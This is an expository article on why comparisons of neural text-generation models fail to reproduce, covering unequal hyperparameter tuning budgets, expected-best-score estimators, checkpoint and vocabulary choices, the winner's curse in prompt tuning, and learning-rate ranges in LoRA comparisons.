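# Reproducibility problems in comparing neural text-generation models: tuning budgets, checkpoint selection, tokenisers and hardware

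## What is compared when two text-generation models are compared

A text-generation model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, at each step assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. Chatbots, translation systems and automatic summarisers all use such models. A paper that introduces a new model or training method nearly always contains a table in which the new one scores higher than a baseline, which is an existing model or method used for comparison. Other people rely on that table when they decide what to use or build on.

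The scores in the table depend on the two designs, but also on how much the researchers tuned each model, how long they trained it, which checkpoint they kept, how their software split the text into tokens, and what hardware they had. A difference in any of these can give the worse design the higher score. Another group that makes different choices may then get the opposite ranking of the same two designs.

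### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two models, A and B, translates German into English better. The researcher takes a large collection of German sentences with English translations and divides it into three parts. The researcher uses the training data to set each model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and the development set, which many papers call the validation set, to choose between versions of a model. The researcher should use the test set only for the final score.

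That last rule is needed because, among fifty versions of a model, the top scorer's lead on the test set is partly due to a chance fit with those particular sentences. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared settings chosen on a validation set with settings chosen on the test set, and found that choosing on the test set caused significant overfitting on every benchmark. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but the comparison was unfair when only one side was.

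Before training, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words, and the researcher decides how many different tokens the vocabulary will contain. Training then proceeds in steps. In each step the model receives a batch of sentence pairs and assigns a probability to every correct next token, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that those probabilities rise. The quantity it pushes down is the loss:

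$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here x is the German sentence, y_t is the t-th token of the reference translation, y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A loss of zero would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The development loss is the same average over the development set.

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher fixes before training starts and that training does not adjust. The learning rate is the size of the step by which training changes the weights, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate rises and falls over the run. The batch size is the amount of text in each step, and the number of epochs is the number of full passes through the training data. Another setting, the seed, is a number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs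 that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models and scores.

Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3*, a language model with three billion weights, using batches of 2.36 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000 steps and fell to zero over the last tenth of the run. Training took 24 days on 384 H100 processors, so developers do not repeat a run of this size dozens of times to find the best learning rate.

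Tuning a model means training it several times with different hyperparameters and keeping the settings that do best on the development set. The search budget is the number of settings tried, or the compute used to try them, and the search range is the span of values searched. The researcher has to limit this search, which creates the first serious chance to favour one model. If the researcher invented model A, it may get forty trials, while model B runs with settings from the paper that introduced it, which were chosen for other data.

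During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. The last checkpoint is not necessarily the best, because a model that passes over a small data set many times starts to memorise it. Researchers can choose the checkpoint with the lowest development loss, or have each checkpoint translate the development set and choose the one whose translations score best. The two methods do not always lead to the same checkpoint. Many researchers also use the development set to decide when to end training. Under this rule, called early stopping, training ends after a fixed number of checks, called the patience, without improvement.

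Translating the test set with the selected checkpoint also requires choosing settings. Translation systems commonly use beam search, which keeps a limited number of partial translations, called the beam width, and extends the most probable ones. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that beyond a certain width, a wider beam almost always made translations worse. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Using the same width for both models may therefore suit one better than the other.

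The last thing compared is the score, which in translation research is usually BLEU. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a system's output also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Programs compute it slightly differently, so BLEU scores from two papers are not always comparable. A good translation can also score badly if its wording differs from the reference. *Salute the Classic* (2024), a study of translation with large language models, therefore pairs BLEU with COMET, a score that uses a language model to assess whether the translation preserves the meaning.

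### The same numbers or the same conclusion

Researchers disagree about what reproducibility means. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine require consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, find that too strict and prefer to call a study reproducible if independent investigators can follow its documentation and draw the same conclusion, even if they write their own code or use other data. Model comparisons need to be reproducible in this second sense, so that independent groups who follow the procedure agree about which model is better.

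Repeating an experiment rarely produces identical scores. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, collected attempts to repeat published experiments under the same conditions. Of the 513 scores they could compare with an original, 77 were identical. Of the 436 that differed, 258 were worse, an imbalance the reviewers could not explain. About a quarter of the differences exceeded five per cent.

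Mismatches like these do not always change a ranking. Belz and colleagues describe a project in which another team rebuilt six systems from a 2018 competition on understanding arguments. Only one system got exactly its old score, but the other five came within 0.036 points of theirs, and the ranking did not change. A researcher can also reproduce the scores from an unfair comparison exactly and learn nothing about which model is better.

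In *Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing*, Cohen, Xia and colleagues distinguish between reproducing a value (a number), a finding (a relation between numbers, such as one system scoring above another) and a conclusion (a broader claim based on the findings). The distinction came from their own work, in which they twice measured how often negation occurs in the same collection of texts and published averages that differed by roughly a factor of two.

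Missing documentation makes all three harder to reproduce. Snelleman and colleagues reviewed 918 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that authors documented their algorithms' settings worse than anything except the implementation.

### How phrase-based translation lost its lead on small data

In 2017 there were still two competing approaches to machine translation. Phrase-based systems, the older kind, count which short phrases correspond in a collection of translated sentences, then assemble a translation from those phrases using a separate model of fluent text. Neural systems use a single trained network for the whole job. They had overtaken phrase-based systems on large data sets, and Koehn and Knowles wanted to know how the two compared on small ones.

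Koehn and Knowles trained phrase-based and neural translation systems on English–Spanish data with about 386 million English words, and on ever smaller fractions of it, down to 1/1024, or about 0.4 million words. On the smallest fraction, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 BLEU and the neural system 1.6. The neural output was fluent but unrelated to the input. For example, the system translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. With 24.1 million words the neural system scored higher, 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the data it led by 31.1 to 28.4. Koehn and Knowles concluded that neural translation cannot "get off the ground" with a few million words or less.

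They had run the neural software mostly on its default settings, with a vocabulary limit of 50,000. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, objected that such settings are typical for large data sets and that nobody had adapted the neural system to small ones. (They also put the crossover at 100 million words, where Koehn and Knowles put it at about 15 million. The larger figure probably refers to a stronger phrase-based system in the same plot, which had an extra language model built from two billion words.)

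Sennrich and Zhang repeated the comparison on German-to-English translations of TED talks. The full set had 159,000 sentence pairs, with 3.2 million English words, and they halved it repeatedly until 5,000 pairs and 100,000 words remained. The table gives their mean BLEU scores over three training runs. Each neural row adds a change to the system in the row above it.

| System | 100,000 words | 3.2 million words |
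|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.87 | 26.60 |
| Neural baseline | 0.00 | 25.70 |
| + regularisation and architecture changes | 7.20 | 31.93 |
| + vocabulary cut from 14,000 to 2,000 | 12.10 | – |
| + batch size cut from 4,000 to 1,000 tokens | 12.40 | 31.97 |
| + stronger dropout | 15.87 | 33.60 |
| + learning rate, depth, label smoothing | 16.57 | 32.80 |

The neural baseline mostly followed the 2017 settings. The stopping rule may also have contributed to its BLEU score of zero. At this data size, the software apparently checked development BLEU every 50 steps with a patience of 10, so a run still at zero after about 500 steps would end. The later systems were checked less often. Sennrich and Zhang did not test how much this mattered.

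The first change, which added 7.20 points, was a bundle of techniques that were standard by 2019. It included a deeper network, layer normalisation (which rescales values inside the network to keep training stable) and several forms of regularisation, which discourages the model from memorising the training data. These included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the correct one. Because the techniques were added together, the table does not show how much each one contributed.

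Cutting the vocabulary added 4.90 points. The tokeniser used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The number of merges is a hyperparameter, and more merges produce a larger vocabulary with rarer tokens. With 100,000 words of English, a vocabulary of 14,000 leaves about seven words of text per entry, which is very little for learning how an entry behaves, while a vocabulary of 2,000 leaves about fifty.

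Smaller batches, which give more weight updates per epoch, raised the score by only 0.30. Stronger dropout, including the removal of whole words at random with a probability of 0.3, then raised it from 12.40 to 15.87, equal to the phrase-based system's score to two decimal places.

The neural system took the lead after the final adjustment, in which Sennrich and Zhang raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005, went back to a shallower network and doubled the label smoothing. It scored 16.57, which was 0.70 more than the phrase-based system. Over three runs each, the standard deviations were 0.26 for the neural system and 0.19 for the phrase-based one, so the margin is weak evidence for declaring a winner at 100,000 words. On the full data set, the same adjustment lowered the neural system's score from 33.60 to 32.80.

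They also tried a lexical model, a small extra network that links source words more directly to their translations. It raised the score on 100,000 words from 12.40 to 13.03 when added after the batch-size change, but lowered the score from 16.57 to 16.10 when added to the final system. Each difference is larger than the standard deviations of the two scores, though each system was run only three times. A researcher who had tested the lexical model only at the earlier stage would have reported an improvement.

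In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the 2017 finding was reproduced. With similar settings, the neural system still lost even on 3.2 million words, scoring 25.70 against 26.60. The broader conclusion about neural translation did not hold up, because it depended on those settings.

The new result does not settle the comparison either, since nearly all of the new tuning went to the neural system. The phrase-based system's software adjusted the weights of its components to maximise BLEU on the development set, as is normal for such systems. But Sennrich and Zhang report no trials of other phrase-based designs, while the neural system went through five rounds of changes. Koehn and Knowles had pointed out that other statistical methods, hierarchical and syntax-based ones, did better than plain phrase-based translation on German–English. Sennrich and Zhang describe their search as "narrow" and guided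 partly by intuition. They do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate the expected best score for a given number of trials on either side, and they do not state which data they used to choose between settings.

How much this matters depends on the amount of data. To catch up, a better phrase-based system would have to gain more than six points at 3.2 million words, which seems unlikely, but less than one point at 100,000 words. Sennrich and Zhang also applied the final German configuration to Korean–English, with about 94,000 sentence pairs, without tuning it again. It scored 10.37, against 6.57 for the phrase-based system and 2.93 for the neural baseline, which is some reassurance that the German settings did not just work by chance.

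All of these neural systems were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token after another. In *Optimizing Transformer for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Araabi and Monz (2020) used the same TED data to tune a Transformer, the newer architecture behind today's large language models. On 5,000 sentence pairs, tuning fifteen hyperparameters one at a time raised the score from 8.3 to 14.3. However, the changes that helped were different. Reducing the vocabulary had added 4.9 points to the recurrent network's score, but a matched reduction added 0.6 to the Transformer's, and smaller batches did not help at all.

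They also rebuilt the recurrent systems and found another reversal. On very small datasets, the Transformer with default settings did much better than the recurrent baseline. After they tuned both models, the recurrent network was ahead, and the Transformer overtook it only with more than 20,000 sentence pairs. Comparing the default settings would therefore have led someone with 5,000 pairs to choose the weaker model.

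Large language models have since changed how much data counts as small in translation. *Salute the Classic* revisited the 2017 challenges with Llama 2, a family of models that could already translate to some extent after initial training on huge amounts of general text. On German to English, the seven-billion-weight version reached its best BLEU score, 41.6, after further training on only 100,000 sentence pairs. The thirteen-billion-weight version peaked at 43.6 with 10,000 pairs and got worse with more. The study also compared these models with conventional translation networks, but used a different rule for choosing checkpoints for each type. The researchers trained the large models for three epochs, saved a checkpoint every 500 steps and reported the best score. They stopped training the conventional networks when results on the development set stopped improving.

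## How the number of tuning trials decides the winner

Sennrich and Zhang did not report how many tuning trials they ran for their neural system. A trial is one training run with one choice of hyperparameters, scored on the development set. The number of trials matters because researchers report the best score they find, and the best of many trials is usually higher than the best of a few.

An extra trial can raise the best score so far but cannot lower it. How far the best score climbs depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose model A scores 30 with every setting, while model B scores 32 with half of its settings and 20 with the other half. B averages 26, but its best score after n trials is 20 only if every trial used a lower-scoring setting, which happens with probability (1/2)^n. Its expected best score is therefore 32 − 12 × (1/2)^n, which is 29 after two trials and 30.5 after three,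 when B overtakes A.

The same thing happens with less artificial scores. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected best score after n trials is μ + c_n σ. The multiplier c_n is 0 for one trial, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so the later trials add less and less. A model B with a lower mean and a wider spread overtakes model A once

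$$c_n > \frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sigma_B-\sigma_A}$$

If B's mean is two points lower and its standard deviation two points higher, the right-hand side is 1 and B takes the lead at the fourth trial. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, because a bad learning rate can ruin a run while even the best settings can raise the score only so far. Estimating the expected best score from the trials themselves is therefore safer.

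### Calculating the expected best score

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to do this without training any more models. Their method assumes random search, in which the researcher draws each setting at random from a fixed search range, independently of the earlier results. Call the development score of one such trial V, and the best of n trials V*. The best score is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, and since the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply:

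$$P(V^*_n \le v) = P(V \le v)^n$$

The probability that the best score is exactly v is the probability that it is at most v, minus the probability that it is below v. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score:

$$E[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\bigl[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\bigr]$$

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Dodge and colleagues replace them with the proportions in the trials the researcher has already run. With B trials, sorted from the lowest score v₍₁₎ to the highest v₍B₎ and without ties, a proportion i/B of the scores is at or below the i-th. The estimate is then

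$$\hat{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

For n = 1, this is the ordinary average. As n grows, the highest scores get more weight, but the estimate never exceeds the best score observed. The method does not predict results for more than B trials.

Dodge and colleagues list five development accuracies for each of two models that sort film-review sentences into five grades from very negative to very positive. Logistic regression, a simple method based on counting words, scored 39.8, 32.0, 38.8, 31.1 and 39.5. A convolutional network, a neural model that looks for informative short sequences of words, scored 38.9, 26.1, 26.4, 40.5 and 36.1. With four trials, the formula gives the five scores, sorted from lowest to highest, weights of 1, 15, 65, 175 and 369, each divided by 625, so the best score has 59 per cent of the total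 weight.

| Trials | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.24 | 33.60 |
| 2 | 38.23 | 36.90 |
| 3 | 39.05 | 38.45 |
| 4 | 39.41 | 39.23 |
| 5 | 39.58 | 39.66 |

Logistic regression leads by 2.64 points after one trial and by 0.18 after four, but the network is ahead after five. Both models are classifiers, but the calculation uses only their scores, so it works equally well for BLEU scores from a translation system. For measures where lower is better, such as development loss, the calculation uses the expected lowest score instead.

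In the full experiment, with 50 trials per model, the lines crossed later, at about ten trials. They cross too early in the small example because the five printed scores include each model's best from all 50 trials (39.8 and 40.5). The network's 40.5 is one of only five printed scores, which makes a score that high look much easier to find than it was.

### Trials, hours and unequal budgets

A count of trials ignores how much computation each trial needs. In that experiment, training the logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and training the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Ten trials would take about 16 seconds for the logistic regression and six and a half minutes for the network.

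Dodge and colleagues therefore used time as the budget when they compared three ways of feeding words to a sentiment classifier. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers. ELMo uses a language model to produce numbers that depend on the surrounding sentence, and a researcher can either freeze that language model or fine-tune it along with the classifier. Earlier work had concluded that freezing was better. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials of each option and also found freezing better for budgets of roughly six hours to a day, but fine-tuning did better with ten days. GloVe was best with less than two hours, unsurprisingly, since a single run took 27 minutes with GloVe and almost two hours with frozen ELMo.

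Dodge and colleagues also retuned four models from a 2018 paper on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which had ranked its own new model first. The expected best score reached the published figure after about two trials for the simplest baseline and about twenty for the new model. The top-scoring model changed with the number of trials, although the three neural models were close together. This is weaker evidence than the sentiment experiments, because the 2018 paper did not give its search ranges and Dodge and colleagues had to choose their own.

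Such omissions were common. The researchers sampled fifty papers at random from a large 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74 per cent reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10 per cent gave the number of trials and 8 per cent the search ranges. The paper for one well-known question-answering model described no search, and the researchers needed 55 trials and 18 days of GPU time before the expected best score matched the published one.

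An unequal comparison can still be informative if the model with the smaller budget wins, because more trials would only have helped it. When the model with the larger budget wins, the reason may be the model, the budget or both. Most papers that introduce a new method report this second kind of result, because the baseline usually gets less tuning. Giving both models the same number of trials does not fully solve the problem. Researchers may have learned from years of work with a popular model which settings to try, so its search range may already be narrow and well placed.

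### A dispute about bias

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the 2019 formula underestimates the expected best score, on average, for any number of trials n above one, unless the scores do not vary at all. This happens because the formula treats n trials as n draws with replacement from the observed scores, so the same trial can turn up several times, whereas real trials would all be different. In five draws from five scores, the top score fails to appear 33 per cent of the time.

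Their alternative takes every possible set of n different trials, notes the best score in each set, and averages:

$$\hat{U}_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,v_{(j)}$$

The fraction is the share of sets in which the j-th lowest score is the best. Of the ten ways to pick three trials out of five, the top score is the best in six, the second-highest in three and the third-highest in one. For the convolutional network this gives 0.6 × 40.5 + 0.3 × 38.9 + 0.1 × 36.1 = 39.58, just below logistic regression's 39.61. With four trials the network leads by 40.18 to 39.74. The crossover therefore moves from between four and five trials to between three and four, although the scores are the same.

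The bias affects the network more than logistic regression. At five trials, the 2019 formula gives the network a score 0.84 points lower than the unbiased formula does, but the gap is only 0.22 points for logistic regression, whose top scores are closer together. The bias is therefore largest for a model that is hard to tune but good at its best. Tang and colleagues found a case in which it reversed the average ranking. They tuned a simple neural network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to sort news stories by topic, and used the scores to build a simulation in which they knew the true curves. With 25 simulated trials per model, the 2019 formula on average ranked the simple network higher for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, even though the LSTM was better.

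Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but argued that variance also matters, because an estimate that is right on average can still vary widely from one search to the next. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the square of the bias plus the variance. They compared the two formulas and a third, even more biased one on simulated scores with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The unbiased formula had the highest variance, the third formula had the lowest, and the 2019 formula had the smallest mean squared error.

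They then tested how often each formula picked the wrong model. They ran 100 trials each for a convolutional network and a simpler linear classifier. On the full data, all three formulas ranked the network higher at every budget, so they treated the network as the better model. They then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of those trials for each model and used each formula to estimate the expected best score for a budget of that many trials. The unbiased formula ranked the linear classifier higher more often than either biased formula did.

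This test is better evidence about ordinary practice than about the dispute. When n equals the number of trials available, only one set of n trials is possible, so the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed, which is the number most papers report. The 2019 formula gives some weight to the next-highest scores, so a single lucky run has less influence. The test also involved only one pair of models, and the better one led at every budget. In Tang and colleagues' example, the better model needed many trials to get ahead, and the bias did more harm.

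Both problems shrink when a researcher runs many more trials than the budget of interest. With 100 trials, the three formulas produced curves that looked roughly the same.

### Confidence bands for tuning curves

A tuning curve plots the best score against the number of trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, argued that the choice between the formulas matters less than which trials the search happens to draw. They reused Tang and colleagues' news-story experiment, which had about 150 trials per model, and drew two samples of 25 trials per model. In one sample, the LSTM's tuning curve overtook the simple network's after 20 trials by the 2019 formula and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, it never did by either formula, so two research groups could have run these searches in good faith and published opposite conclusions.

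Researchers usually express such uncertainty with the bootstrap, in which they resample the observed trials many times, recalculate the estimate each time and report the range that contains most of the results. It works badly here because no resample can contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues found that, with 50 observed trials and a budget of 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 70 per cent of the time.

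Lourie and colleagues instead use the fact that, for any continuous distribution of scores, one can calculate how the i-th lowest of B randomly sampled scores is likely to rank among all the scores the search could produce. With 25 trials, for instance, there is a 5 per cent chance that more than 11 per cent of the settings in the search range would beat the best one found. The method sets such limits for every observed score and adjusts them so that they all hold together with a chosen probability. These limits enclose the true function P(V ≤ v). Raising them to the power n encloses the corresponding function for the best of n trials, which gives upper and lower limits for the tuning curve.

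They recommend plotting the median best score, which half of all searches would reach or exceed, instead of the expected best score. For example, the imaginary model B has an expected best score of 29 after two trials, although three out of four searches would reach 32. The median is also more practical because a remote possibility of an extreme score can make the limits for an average very wide.

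In simulations based on 1,024 real trials for each of two language-understanding models, DeBERTa and its successor DeBERTaV3, the bands contained the true median curve as often as they should. With only 48 trials each, the two models' 80 per cent bands did not overlap at any budget, which is strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better on that task. For the two news-story classifiers, the bands from 25 trials overlapped, so there was too little data to choose between them.

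For DeBERTaV3, getting a useful upper limit on the tuning curve up to a given number of trials, at 80 per cent confidence, took about 6.25 times that number. At that ratio, a claim about what ten trials will find would need more than sixty. That is practical for a small classifier, but not for a language model that takes weeks to train.

The bands also apply only to the search range the researcher chose. A narrow range around good settings makes any model look easy to tune, and if the range excludes a model's best setting, no number of trials will find it.

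### A standard LSTM overtakes its successors

The best-known demonstration with language models predates all of these formulas. In 2017, researchers were regularly publishing new kinds of recurrent network that beat the LSTM, which dates from 1997, at predicting the next word. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that differences in tuning explained part of the progress. They compared the LSTM with two successors. One, the recurrent highway network, passes its internal state through several processing steps for each word. The other, NAS, is named after neural architecture search, the automatic procedure that produced it after testing thousands of designs.

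They gave every model the same number of weights, either 10 million or 24 million, and let an automatic tuner decide how to divide them between the word representations and the recurrent part. The tuner also set the learning rate, several kinds of dropout and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This tuner, Google's Vizier, does not search at random. It builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose which ones to try next. The search ran until the results apparently stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. (A grid with five values for each of that model's six remaining settings would have needed 15,625 trials. Melis and colleagues put it at nearly 8,000, having calculated 6⁵ instead of 5⁶.)

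The table shows perplexity on the test set, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. Penn Treebank is a small collection of newspaper text, and Wikitext-2 is about twice as large and consists of Wikipedia articles. The first column gives earlier published results for models of similar size, with the number of weights in brackets.

| Model | Published, Penn Treebank | Retuned, 10 million | Retuned, 24 million | Retuned, 24 million, Wikitext-2 |
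|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM came last in the published results but first after retuning. Even with 10 million weights, it beat the best published NAS result, a perplexity of 62.4 from a model with 54 million. All three models improved, but the LSTM's perplexity fell by more than ten points and the others' by about three or four. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, while the LSTM had been a baseline that nobody had much reason to improve. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs, but another team working at the same time also reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of 24 million weights.

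Earlier researchers had carried their Penn Treebank settings over to Wikitext-2. A single-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, and 65.9 after tuning on Wikitext-2 itself. With the Penn Treebank settings, it would have finished behind both rivals.

To measure how much scores depended on luck, Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with different seeds. The variation amounted to about 0.4 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. The LSTM's lead of 1.4 over NAS on Penn Treebank meets that standard. However, they had tuned the LSTM separately at three depths (one, two and four layers) and NAS only with one layer. Among single-layer models with 24 million weights, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie by the same standard. At 10 million weights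 and on Wikitext-2, the single-layer LSTM was still ahead by three to four points, so the overall conclusion does not depend on the extra tuning.

On a third data set, where the models predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, the LSTM and the highway network tied and NAS came last. None of the retuned models matched the best published result there, probably because Melis and colleagues trained them for only about a tenth as long as the highway network's inventors had.

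The study searched until nothing improved, so it compared the three models only at the large-budget end of their tuning curves. Its results do not show which model a researcher with twenty trials should use. The formulas for the expected best score cannot be used to work this out from the study's trials, because they assume that trials are independent, and Vizier chose each setting based on earlier results.

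### How far a winning score overstates itself

When more tuning trials raise the best score, part of the increase comes from finding a better setting and part from luck, such as a favourable seed or a chance fit with the development set. The part due to luck does not carry over to new data, so the best score is an overestimate, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Melis and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they retrained their winning models. The development perplexities the tuner had selected were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. Choosing the best of many checkpoints from a single run inflates a score in the same way.

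Users of current large language models often tune the prompt (the instructions and worked examples that accompany each question) rather than the weights. An automatic tuner writes several versions of the prompt, tries them on benchmark questions and keeps the one that scores highest. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of using the same questions both to choose the prompt and to report its score.

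The first simulation compared two equally good systems on a 500-question test. Every version of both systems would answer 59.6 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, so choosing between versions could bring no real benefit. When both systems had three versions, the best score overstated the true accuracy by about 1.5 points, and the first system won 48 per cent of the comparisons, close to the even chance it should have had. When the first system had ten versions and the second had three, the first won 76 per cent. With fifty versions against three, its best score was 4.0 points too high and it won 94 per cent.

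The overstatement in such a case grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as the test gets longer. With H versions and M questions, it is at most of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log H}{M}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single question. Four times as many questions would halve it. Putting an ordinary margin of error around the winning score does not help much. In a related simulation with fifty equally good versions, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 49 per cent of the time, because its centre was too high.

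In the experiment with real models, Zhang and colleagues used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven openly available models with two tuners, random search and a widely used tool called DSPy, at four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens. In each of the resulting 176 cases, they tested whether the tuned system was better than the same model with its default prompt.

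The winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. In 67 of the 176 cases (38 per cent), that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had helped, counting exact ties as wrong. Random search on the law questions produced the most wrong conclusions, 29 out of 44, while DSPy produced four on the same questions.

Those figures exaggerate the problem because the reference value is the score of a rule that picks at random from the tuner's shortlist of six or ten prompts, slightly favouring the better ones, rather than the true score of the winning prompt. A prompt that scores ten percentage points more than another is only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The truly best prompt on the list should score above that average, so some of the 67 "wrong" answers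 may have been right about the prompt a user would deploy.

Zhang and colleagues address this in a second analysis, judging each way of reporting a score against its own target. For the winning prompt, the target is the performance expected from picking the top scorer on a fresh set of questions. The overstatement then falls to 0.22 points and the number of wrong directions to 11 of 176, or 6 per cent.

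That is probably too favourable, because they made the fresh sets by resampling the questions they already had and treated each prompt's average on those questions as its true quality. If a prompt happened to suit those questions, its luck was counted as quality. The simulation avoids this problem because its designers fixed the true scores in advance, but it describes the extreme case in which all versions are equally good and any apparent gain from searching is luck.

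## Learning-rate ranges that suit one model and not the other

A search range that misses one model's best learning rate can decide a comparison, because the best rate can differ tenfold or more between models that perform equally well. Trying the same few rates on both models may be unfair, because those rates may suit only one of them.

### Why the best rate differs

Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the move is the learning rate multiplied by the slope of the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, and let e be its distance from the best value. If the loss is a parabola,

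$$L(e)=\frac{c}{2}e^2$$

then c is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope gets steeper away from the bottom. The slope at e is ce, so a step with learning rate η changes the error to

$$e_{\text{new}}=e-\eta c e=(1-\eta c)\,e$$

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηc. At a rate of 1/c this factor is zero, so one step reaches the bottom. Lower rates approach it gradually. Rates between 1/c and 2/c overshoot, but each step still ends closer to the bottom than it began. Above 2/c each step ends farther away, and training diverges.

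Suppose a researcher compares a method with curvature 1 and a method with curvature 10, and tries learning rates of 0.3 and 1 on both. The low-curvature method finishes in one step at a rate of 1. The high-curvature method diverges at both rates, because each step multiplies its error by −2 at the lower rate and by −9 at the higher one. After ten steps at 0.3, its error is 1,024 times as large as at the start. At a rate of 0.1, it would also have finished in one step. With a grid of 0.01 and 0.1, the high-curvature method would therefore have won, because the low-curvature method still has 35 per cent of its initial error after ten steps at 0.1.

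Real models have many weights, and the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The curvature in the sharpest direction, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It limits the learning rate for the whole model, because above 2/λ the error grows in that direction, even if the rate is too low for all the others. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites classical theory that puts the efficient rate between 1/λ and 2/λ, and later work in which modern networks did best between 2/λ and 12/λ. Rates above 2/λ can work because a real loss is not a parabola, and a step that is too large can land the model in a flatter region where the same rate is safe. The theory therefore predicts which of two methods needs the lower rate better than it predicts the rate itself.

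### Nine LoRA variants after retuning

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether untuned learning rates explained a long series of reported improvements to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning a model that has already learned from large amounts of general text. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

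$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

x is the input to one layer and h is its output. The rank r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α is a fixed number that scales the addition. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, but LoRA with rank 8 trains only 65,536 instead.

LoRA starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is unchanged before training begins. Many variants change this start. PiSSA breaks W down into components and moves the r largest into A and B, leaving the rest of W fixed. MiLoRA does the same with the r smallest. LoRA-GA derives the starting values from the slope of the loss on a sample of the training data. Other variants, such as DoRA, start like LoRA but use the matrices differently. The PiSSA paper reported an improvement of around 10 per cent on a mathematics test, and the DoRA paper reported one of 37.2 per cent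 on commonsense questions.

Lee and colleagues first checked how much tuning papers had done before making such claims. They collected 64 papers (54 from conferences and journals, and ten preprints) that proposed a LoRA variant and compared it with plain LoRA. They classed 46 of these as using a fixed learning rate for plain LoRA, meaning that the paper tried fewer than three values. The 46 include the LoRA-GA paper, which tried two. Only one paper tuned both the learning rate and the batch size and also compared the methods at several ranks. Many of the papers that did tune reported only the best score, so readers cannot tell whether the range included each method's best rate.

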